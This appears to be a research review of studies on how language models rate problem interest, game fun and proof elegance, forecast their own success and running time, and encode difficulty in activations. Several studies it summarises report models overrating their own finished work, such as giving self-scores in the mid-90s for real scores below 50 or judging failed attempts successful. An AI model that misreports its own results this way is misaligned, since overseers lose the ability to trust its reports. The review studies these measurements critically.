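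If the models do confuse interest with difficulty, a program that prompts a model for interesting problems may mostly get hard ones. In the same study, four reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning about the AMC problems they later rated as interesting, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that length could serve as a sign of interest. But the models also reasoned for longer about problems they rated as difficult, and since the two ratings nearly coincide, length may reflect difficulty alone. On olympiad problems, the link between length and interest disappeared.

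### Reasons for finding a problem interesting

The 48 IMO contestants rated eleven qualities from "not important" to "very important". The qualities included a natural statement, a surprising result, new ideas, and several very different solutions. For every quality, the contestants' answers covered the whole scale. Each model answered the same questions 50 times, and most models used only one or two points on the scale for each quality. Only the answers from Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B had a spread like the contestants'.

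This shows that the models' reasons are uniform, not that they are wrong. The contestants are again 48 people with different tastes, while each model is one respondent. A model that picked its answers almost at random would also cover the whole scale.

Testing whether a model can identify why people like a particular problem would be more informative. Each contestant rated four olympiad problems and ticked reasons for the ratings, but the problems came from a large pool, and most received only one or two responses. Mishra and colleagues judged these too few to compare with the models problem by problem. The reasons contestants ticked most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution, all of which apply to the windmill problem.

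### Judging problems that models wrote

In Mishra and colleagues' test of problem writing, Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 wrote 30 contest problems each. Twelve of the 90 problems, all by Mistral 7B, made no sense or had no correct answer. The researchers removed these and showed 24 of the remaining problems to new participants, with 15 people seeing each one.

The average interest ratings were 59 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, with intervals about 12 to 18 points wide. The model whose spread of ratings was closest to people's was therefore no better at writing problems. If anything it was the worst, because 40% of its problems were unusable, which the ratings don't reflect.

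The participants' ratings are somewhat suspect. One of Mistral 7B's problems came second in its batch of twelve, with an average of 75. It gives two pairs of linear equations and asks for the remainder when d is divided by i, but the equations as printed in the paper give d = 11.4 and i = 3, so the question has no proper answer. It still passed the researchers' check, and participants rated it highly after spending at least a minute on it. Crowdworkers seem to have been rating how a problem looks. Experts who have to solve the problems, like those who have rated generated programming problems, would judge them more strictly.

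The models predicted people's ratings of the generated problems much less well than their ratings of the human-written ones. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with a correlation of 0.34, or an R² of 0.11. Models that had matched people well on the human-written problems did no better than the rest on the generated ones. The correlation between how well models matched people on the two sets was −0.45, which could be due to chance with so few models.

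Mishra and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be lower because the generated problems are too different from human ones. When they mapped the problems by text similarity, the two kinds fell into separate regions. A simpler explanation is that the generated set had no routine problems like 28 + 13. All 24 were attempts at an interesting contest question, and their average ratings seem to have stayed between 43 and 83. Each average also came from only 15 people. Such a narrow range and so few raters would lower any predictor's correlation. With only 24 problems, GPT-OSS's correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.65. But a program that generates problems and picks the best has to choose from a set like this, so the lower correlation may be the more relevant one.

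### Which games are fair, and which are fun

Many of the same researchers had earlier studied board games. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 450 human judgements of 121 newly invented games and asked models the same questions. The questions were how each game was likely to turn out for the players (its expected payoff), which shows whether the game is fair, and how much fun it would be. Because the games were new, a model could not repeat what people had written about them.

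A game's payoff can be calculated mathematically if both players are perfect, but people make mistakes. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw with perfect play, yet between two ordinary players, whoever goes first wins more often. Someone who judges the game by imagining a few rounds will therefore say that it favours the first player, which is true of most real games.

Collins and colleagues found that reasoning models generally matched people's judgements better than models without reasoning, but that models matched people less well as they came closer to the mathematically correct answers. More ability improves a model's predictions of human judgements up to a point, then makes them worse. GPT-5's difficulty ratings for exam questions fit the same pattern.

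Fun has no correct answer even in theory, and the models rated it more erratically. More advanced models were not reliably better at matching either the average or the spread of people's ratings. Among OpenAI's models, the fit went up and down from non-reasoning to reasoning models. To look for the cause, Collins and colleagues examined what the models wrote before giving a rating. Most models considered how challenging a game was and how much strategy it allowed. They differed in how often they considered its balance and length, which may explain some of the differences in their ratings. The emphasis on challenge resembles a result of the maths study, in which models treated interest and difficulty as nearly the same thing.

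### Elegance in proofs

Elegance may be easier to judge than interest, because mathematicians have a fairly specific idea of what makes a proof elegant. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, told their annotators that an elegant proof uses a trick, a symmetry, an invariant or a principled shortcut, and gives the reader an "aha" moment. Proofs that rely on long algebra or many separate cases count as inelegant when a cleaner route exists.

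For each problem, the annotators compared two correct proofs, both by language models. One problem asks how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. A rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction along its row and column, so every rook must be the first or last in its row or column. The proof by Step 3.5 Flash starts with the rooks that are not on the edge of the board. If such a rook is, say, the leftmost in its row, the square at the left end of that row must be empty. Each interior rook can be matched in this way to a different empty edge square, so the total cannot exceed the number of edge squares, 8,096. Filling the edge achieves this number. Gemini 3 Flash reached the same answer by counting overlapping sets of rooks. Both annotators found Step's proof more elegant, although it was about a quarter longer.

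Three of the paper's authors did most of the annotation. They agreed about elegance 89% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. An outside annotator with olympiad experience agreed with them 73% of the time. Agreement may have been higher among the authors because they had discussed the project and come to share a taste, but the difference could also be luck, since the outsider judged only 22 pairs (a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 91%). Both figures are higher than the 58% agreement about which proof was wordier.

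Petrov and colleagues used a model, GPT-OSS 120B, to compare proofs on two qualities related to elegance, though not on elegance itself. It agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time on computational ease (how little calculation and notation a reader must work through) and 85% of the time on cognitive simplicity (how easy the ideas are to follow). People agreed with one another about as often. When the model instead scored each proof separately from 0 to 10, its agreement with people fell to about 66% on both qualities, so models again do better at comparing two things than at rating one.

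Of these two qualities, computational ease is the better proxy for elegance, but it is still a rough one. Its correlation with elegance in the human annotations was 0.51, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. For a probability problem about stickers on a die, both annotators judged GPT-5.4's solution more elegant than the alternative even though they also said it involved more computation, so a judge that went by computational ease would have picked the other solution.

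With that caution, the judge's comparisons give some idea of which models write elegant proofs. Petrov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the comparisons into ratings, on a scale where a model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win 73% of their comparisons. They compared two models only on problems that both had solved.

| Model | Computational ease | Problems solved |
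|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1636 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1609 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1566 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1414 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1027 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 852 | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 829 | 49% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs would beat GLM-5's about 88% of the time. The three models that solved the most problems also wrote the least laborious proofs, but below them the two rankings differ. Qwen3.5-397B solved the fewest problems of the 13 main models, yet its proofs ranked fourth. Petrov and colleagues read some of them and attribute the rating to the model's tendency to use elegant ideas, especially in geometry, where most other models used coordinates and long calculations.

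These ratings describe what models do by default, and models can evidently find proofs with less computation than the ones they usually write. When Petrov and colleagues asked models for less computation, every model's rating rose, by a median of 250 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 444. This lowered the median model's solve rate by 2.3 percentage points, though one model's fell by 13.

Including incorrect proofs changed the ratings considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 376 points on computational ease, while Step 3.5 Flash, which solves about a third of the problems, gained 326 and came first. Its failed proofs tended to be high-level arguments that skipped the hard part, and the judge preferred them to correct proofs that worked through it.

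## Models' forecasts of their own success and running time

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer to a question, the chance that they knew it. The estimates were good on questions like those in the training set but poorly calibrated on new kinds of question.

Most research since then has asked models, after they answer, how confident they are. Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs its prospective confidence, the chance of success it states before it starts. Models' difficulty ratings for exam questions poorly predicted their own mistakes, but those ratings were about how hard the questions were for students, so it is fairer to test models by asking about their own chances of success.

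### Forecasts before short coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench test set. Each model read a task and gave a percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. The researchers warned in the prompt that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. The model wrote the code in a separate session, and the researchers checked whether it worked.

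Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to predict a higher chance of success on the tasks they went on to solve. Since each model attempted each task only once, luck probably lowered these AUROCs a little.

Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except for Claude. Each more capable Claude model overestimated itself less than the one before, and the AUROCs seemed to rise too. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. But Claude started out worse, and most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

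Barkan and colleagues had to switch off reasoning in the models that have it, because on a task this short a model could solve the whole problem in its hidden reasoning and then report whether it had succeeded instead of forecasting it. The results therefore describe these models in a weakened state. Some of them may have overestimated themselves because they were judging what they can do with reasoning on, but models that never had hidden reasoning were also overconfident.

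### Forecasts that cost money

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor. It saw nine coding contracts one after another, and for each it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could still see the earlier contracts and their outcomes. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences for each model.

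Despite its failures, GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, which is the right proportion, and its profit rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. All models still forecast success more than half the time, even though they had failed half of the tasks they could see.

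The successful models did not get much better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve at all. They made money by becoming more selective about which tasks they accepted. Suppose a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It gives five solvable tasks chances of 95%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%, and five unsolvable ones 90%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 70%. If it accepts anything above 50%, it takes all ten and earns nothing. If it keeps the same forecasts but accepts only tasks above 82%, it takes five, solves four and earns $3.

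If p is the true chance of success, a contract's expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept whenever p is above 50%. The models' decisions were consistent with a higher cut-off, which economists call risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally but that their inflated forecasts cost them money. The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks, because the models gave the forecast and the decision in the same line of text, so we would expect the two to agree. It is also easy to find a cut-off that fits a model that accepts nearly every contract.

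The choice of tasks limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore do well with a general sense of which coding tasks are hard, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to explore and edit real code, with up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, for each issue. They updated their forecast after every call. Reasoning could stay on in this experiment because the models couldn't fix a bug before opening the code.

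Most models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose at first and then fell below where they had started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, which separated these from the rest, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail. Most OpenAI models got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Models that reasoned were no better than models that didn't, and sometimes worse.

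The study has no human forecasts for comparison. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people predicted theirs, or better. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't distinguish models from people.

### Newer models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models' confidence before they attempted terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to set up software, repair code or process data. The researchers compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and a version of it further trained for terminal work, Tmax-9B. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They measured the true success rate over up to 32 attempts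 per task.

The table covers two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each forecast is the solve rate plus the gap that Suvarna and colleagues report, so it could be off by a point.

| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: forecast | Gap | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
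| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

All three models overestimated their solve rates, and the weakest model did so most. But they forecast lower rates on the second benchmark, which was harder. Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate was 20 points lower there, and its forecast was about 17 points lower. The overestimate was almost constant across benchmarks.

The models' forecasts differ less than their abilities do. On TBLite, Tmax-9B's success rate is 13 percentage points higher than that of the model it came from, yet its forecast is about three points lower. The gap between its forecast and its success rate is therefore smaller mainly because it got better at the tasks. In an extreme case, a Terminal-Bench task on token authentication for a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Sometimes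 a small model does forecast a low chance on a task it usually fails. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

Models judge success imperfectly even when they can see the finished work. Suvarna and colleagues also had each model pick, from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, the one most likely to have worked. On TBLite, a random pick would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. On the task that Qwen3.5-9B had solved only once, it judged 31 of its 32 attempts to be successful.

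Recent models differ in whether they overrate or underrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), models rebuilt programs from scratch and then estimated their own test scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This could continue the Claude trend in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, although Opus 5 made these estimates after doing the work, so they were not forecasts. Opus 5 also greatly overrated itself at least once. When it and Sol tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, both guessed about 70%, but the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

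### How long will it take?

Running time is a second measure of difficulty. Unlike success rate, it can distinguish between tasks that a model always solves. But it is a strange thing to ask a language model about, because it depends on the hardware and the server load, which the model can't observe.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to building a search-pattern engine, and then timed them. On average, GPT-5's estimates were 7.0 times the real duration (median 6.1) and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times (median 3.6). The paper's headline figure of four to seven times comes from these two models and does not hold for the other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, which are small open models. Their median estimates were too short, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration, and their estimates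 had no clear relation to how long the tasks took. GPT-5's estimates did correlate with the real durations, at 0.55.

The models were also nearly always right about which of two randomly paired tasks would take longer, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then built 26 harder pairs. In 11 of them, the task that looked harder was the quicker one, and GPT-5 got only two of these right. Garikaparthi takes this as proof that the model goes by how complex a task looks. It probably does, but that rule usually works, and anyone who used it would fail on pairs picked to break it. Some pairs also differed very little in running time, such as 8.3 against 8.4 seconds. If all four models tested had been guessing, the chance that at least one would do this badly is about 12%.

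The *AgentTime* experiments used newer models and longer tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, asked each model how many minutes it would need, and timed it in a separate run with no time limit. In the table, the typical miss is the average factor by which estimates were off in either direction, while in the average bias, overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

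| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Typical miss | Average bias | Median forecast | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8× | about 3× too long | 15 min | 6 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9× | 1.4× too long | 15 min | 10 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6× | 1.3× too long | 15 min | 13 min |

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias known as the planning fallacy.

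The forecasts rose roughly in line with the real times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β × log(running time)

If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and if β is 0, every task gets the same forecast. For Sol and Fable 5.1, β was 0.89, so a task that takes ten times as long would get a forecast about eight times as long. For Astra, β was 1.12, so the forecast would be about 13 times as long.

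### Whose time is it?

Garikaparthi suggests that the models are estimating how long the task would take a person. Their training text contains a lot of information about how long things take people, but not about how fast a particular model runs. A model also has no clock while it writes.

If this is right, making a model slower should not change its estimates. The experiments with GPT-5's reasoning effort seem consistent with this. Its median estimate was 7.8 times too long at the minimal setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest, because the model took longer and so came closer to its estimate. But the results for Qwen3-8B suggest otherwise. With reasoning on, it wrote three to five times as much text, yet its median ratio of estimated to real time fell only from 0.78 to 0.59. If its estimates had stayed the same while its running time grew that much, the ratio would have fallen to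 about 0.2. Some of its estimates must have risen too, unless a limit on output length kept the runs short.

Different models should also give similar forecasts, and they do. The three models in the *AgentTime* table had the same median forecast, although Fable 5.1 took about twice as long as Sol. In an earlier round of the same research, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both expected to need roughly an hour and a half to rebuild most programs. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, which made it look well calibrated, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. The models seem to share an idea of how long such tasks take, but it isn't simply the time a person would need, since rebuilding a program can take a person days.

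The most direct test of whether models distinguish their own running time from a person's is to ask them to estimate both. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this in 4,100 sessions with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models' estimates for themselves were slightly shorter than those for other AI agents. Rewording the question without changing whose time it was about, for example by replacing "complete" with "finish", shifted the estimates by only about 10%. The simple version of the hypothesis is therefore wrong, at least for these two models, because they distinguish their own time from a person's.

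Neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, but both expected to be about ten times as fast on long ones. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast version of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 predicted eight hours for itself and 4,000 for a person, or about two years of full-time work. The main exception was tasks that involve clicking through a graphical desktop, which both models expected people to do faster.

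The results better fit a milder version of the hypothesis, in which the models start from something like the time a person would need and shorten it for themselves only when the task is big. If so, they should overestimate short tasks the most. Fable 5 and Sol did so in a preliminary study, and Garikaparthi also found the largest errors on tasks lasting seconds. In the main *AgentTime* experiment, though, the pattern is slight for Sol and Fable 5.1, and Astra's forecasts tend toward the opposite. The experiments don't show where the models' sense of their own speed comes from, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models could learn it from timestamps in records of earlier runs.

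The models appear to have no direct measure of elapsed time. Sol's estimates of how long a finished task had taken were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the record of its work included timestamps. When the researchers removed these and other clues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra rose to about 2.6.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration, or adjusting forecasts using past results, can fix their level but not their order. The level often seems to be the bigger problem. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on predicting facts about people and things from rows of data, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Over 31 datasets, GPT-4o-mini's median AUROC, a measure of ordering, was 0.72, but its stated probabilities were typically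 24 points away from the observed frequencies. On many datasets they were too high, or too low, across the whole scale. When Ren and colleagues asked the models to forecast their own performance on each dataset, GPT-4o's answers bore some relation to its results, but the smaller models' answers bore almost none, so the order of their forecasts was wrong too.

The contract experiment shows how much changing the overall level of a model's forecasts can help, even when their ranking of tasks is mediocre. On the terminal tasks, a correction based on one benchmark would also work well on the other. Subtracting each model's average overestimate on TBLite from its Terminal-Bench forecasts would leave those forecasts only two or three points too high on average.

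Even after subtracting each model's average overestimate, individual forecasts would be poor. Qwen3.5-9B's 88% on the authentication task would become 50%, for a task it never solved. Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. On TBLite these were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and about 0.30 and 0.40 for Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The correction would bring them to roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. But a model that ignored the task and always forecast its own average success rate would do about as well, scoring about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. The forecasts may still rank the tasks usefully, since forecasts that vary too much can worsen the Brier score even when their order is right, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report an AUROC that would settle this.

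Recalibrating running-time forecasts would help Sol a lot, but Astra and Fable 5.1 hardly at all. If the errors follow a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing Sol's forecasts by three would cut its typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would cut Astra's only from 2.9 to 2.8 and Fable 5.1's from 2.6 to 2.5. The remaining error is scatter, some of it because the same model can take longer on one run than on the next. With errors of this size, a model would correctly order two tasks about two times in three if one takes twice as long as the other, and about nine times in ten if it takes ten times as long. That is enough to tell a quick question from an afternoon's work, but it may not be enough among tasks of the same kind. When the models rebuilt programs, β was only 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5.

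None of these studies fitted a correction on one set of tasks and tested it on another. The closest is a small trial in which Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off its time estimate had been on one task. Its estimates were 13.2 times too long on average for five tasks before the feedback and 2.3 times too long for five different tasks after it, though the later tasks may have been easier to estimate.

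The Sonnet models' forecasts late in a task are harder to correct. The models grow more confident on tasks they are going to fail, which worsens the ranking of tasks by chance of success, and adjusting the final numbers cannot restore it. Improving the ranking requires more informative evidence, such as the model's record on similar tasks or its activations, from which a probe can predict success.

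## What probes of a model's activations show about difficulty

A model's activations may contain information about a question's difficulty that its written rating leaves out. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small predictor fitted to the activations, and probes seem to do far better than asking the model. GPT-4.1's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with how hard exam questions were for students, while *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) reports 0.88 for a probe on contest maths. Much of this gap probably has more ordinary causes, so it doesn't by itself show that models contain information about difficulty for people that they can't express in a rating.

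### Fitting a probe

Researchers fit the probe to activations from the end of the prompt. In a chat model, the prompt ends with a few markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. These markers are the same for every question, so any difference in their activations comes from the question.

At each marker, each layer produces a list of activations h, often several thousand numbers long, and the probe's prediction is a weighted sum of them:

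predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

With more weights than questions, ordinary regression could match the known difficulties exactly and still fail on new questions. Ridge regression prevents this by choosing the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + penalty × sum of squared weights

The penalty keeps the weights small, so the probe can't rely heavily on a number that happened to fit a few questions.

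Researchers don't know in advance which layer and marker will work best, so they fit a probe for each combination and choose the best by cross-validation. They split the questions into five parts, fit the probe on four, predict the difficulty of the questions in the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. The probe's score is the rank correlation between predicted and known difficulty, averaged over the five parts.

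Choosing the highest-scoring of many probes favours those that scored well by luck. Lugoloobi and Russell report the chosen probe's score on the same five parts of the data they used to choose it, so their figures are somewhat optimistic. In a later study, Lugoloobi and colleagues chose each probe using 800 contest questions and then tested it once on 2,975 others. The correlations were still between 0.83 and 0.87, so luck explains little of the result.

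### Where the difficulty labels come from

Both studies took their human difficulty labels from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which contains six sets of problems and gives each problem a difficulty from 0 to 1.

For three of the sets, they used people's results. The maths set has about 4,000 questions from US contests, which publish the share of entrants who solved each question. Ding and colleagues converted these shares into difficulties with a version of the Rasch formula that allows for guessing:

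P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer, which would be about 0.2 for a question with five options. An AMC 10 question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes has a difficulty of 0.13. A question from HMMT, a much harder contest, has a difficulty of 0.78. It asks how many different integers a 16 × 16 table can contain if no row or column has more than four different integers.

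The other two human sets are programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and chess puzzles from Lichess. For these, the researchers treated each attempt as a game between the person and the problem. When a strong contestant fails to solve a problem, the problem's rating goes up, as a chess player's does after beating a strong opponent.

The labels for the remaining three sets come from the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. These sets cover school maths word problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and common-sense questions (Winogrande).

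### Human difficulty in 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes to 60 open-weight models on three of the six sets. To see whether larger models did better, they fitted the formula

1 − correlation = C × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, a measure of the model's size. The left side is the gap between the probe and a perfect ranking. The last column of the table converts α into the share of this gap that disappears when a model is ten times as large.

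| Problems | Labels from | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | α | Gap closed by a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | People | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.045 | 10% |
| Codeforces | People | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.066 | 14% |
| GSM8K | Models | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.020 | 5% |

Lugoloobi and Russell report that probes get clearly better at predicting the human labels as models get larger. On contest maths, though, the effect is small. Making a model ten times larger would raise a correlation of 0.85 to only about 0.865. The correlation was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny coding model, and 0.83 for a version 64 times larger. The tiny model presumably can't solve most of these problems, so the probe must be estimating their difficulty from something simpler than the solution.

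The researchers conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models. But the human labels are for contest questions, while the model labels are for GSM8K, which consists entirely of school word problems and so probably varies less in difficulty. The GSM8K labels also measure difficulty for thousands of other models, which may have struggled with different questions from the model under study. A fair comparison needs human and model labels for the same problems.

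### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues made that comparison by having models attempt the contest questions many times, then fitting one probe to the questions' difficulty for people and another to the model's own success rates. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that can reason at low, medium or high effort. As baselines, they also fitted predictors that used question length and word frequencies, giving more weight to words that few questions use.

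| Rank correlation with | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model difficulty: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model difficulty: word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

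Probes predict human difficulty better than model difficulty, even on the same problems. The difference could come from the labels, since each human label averages over many entrants, while a single model's failures may be more idiosyncratic. Word frequencies also predict human difficulty better, so the gap doesn't have to mean that the activations represent it better.

The probe's rank correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.40 as GPT-OSS reasons for longer, partly because of how it was measured. The model's most common answer over five attempts was right for 60% of the questions at low effort and 84% at high effort. When a model solves nearly everything, most questions tie for easiest, and even a perfect predictor can't get a high rank correlation. If every question were either solved or unsolved, the maximum would be √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share solved. This maximum drops by about a quarter,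 from 0.85 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the probe's correlation drops by about a third. Ties could therefore explain much of the fall, though this is only a rough guide because the real labels have six possible values, from zero to five successes.

The AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it still fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on the contest questions, so some of the loss seems real. On MATH, a separate set of 5,000 test problems, it stayed at about 0.85.

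Lugoloobi and colleagues highlight a larger fall, from 0.78 to 0.64, in the average AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, another US contest. At high effort, the model failed only two of the AIME questions, so the AIME AUROC of 0.375 depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. Without the AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The paper's suggestion that a non-linear probe can recover some of the lost information also depends on those two questions, because on MATH and GSM8K at high effort the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one.

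There is better evidence that the two kinds of difficulty are distinct. At every level of reasoning effort, the probe for model difficulty predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the actual human difficulties did. Its predictions also correlated less with human difficulty at high effort (about 0.45) than at low effort (about 0.65). A model's activations therefore contain some information about its own chance of success beyond how hard the problem is for people. GPT-OSS also wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people find hard, including ones it could reliably solve, so a long chain is a poor predictor of failure.

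### Words, contests and topics

Word frequencies alone have a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, so much of the probe's success may come from fairly superficial features of the questions. Compared with word frequencies alone, the probe raises the correlation by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for model difficulty. Gains at different points on the correlation scale aren't strictly comparable, but there is no clear sign that the activations add more information about how hard the questions are for people than about how hard they are for the model.

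A probe could predict difficulty just by identifying which contest a question came from. The maths set mixes contests for younger pupils with much harder ones, and their questions differ in style as well as difficulty. If the contest accounted for half of the variation in difficulty, a predictor based only on the contest would have a correlation of about 0.71. Neither study reports how well the probes rank questions within a single contest, which an examiner arranging an exam would need.

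A model might also remember a question's place in its contest. AMC questions run roughly from easy to hard, and websites have listed them with their numbers for years. A model that remembered a question as the last one on the paper could rank it among the hardest without judging its difficulty. Memory probably isn't the main explanation, because probes of the tiny coding model still reached 0.84, and such a small model is unlikely to have memorised thousands of positions. Testing probes on contests held after a model's training would settle the question.

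*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checked for some shortcuts on a different dataset, DeepMath. Its difficulty labels are grades, mostly from 3 to 9, based on opinions of the problems rather than the results of people who attempted them. The paper measured how much of the probe's correlation remained after controlling for a problem's topic, its length and the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. It also applied the same probes, without refitting, to 500 MATH problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

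| Model | DeepMath | DeepMath, after controls | MATH, without refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that all the correlations stayed positive after the controls, but for Qwen almost no correlation was left. The controls may remove too much, since some topics are harder than others and the model's uncertainty could be part of how it represents difficulty. But a probe that mostly detects the topic won't help anyone choose between two problems on the same topic.

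*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting whether small models answer questions correctly. The questions fell into categories with success rates from about 20% to 62%. Using the activations improved predictions by at most about three points over the best of the simple predictors, one of which used the category, and this gain was within the noise.

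### Whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that passed all these checks would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

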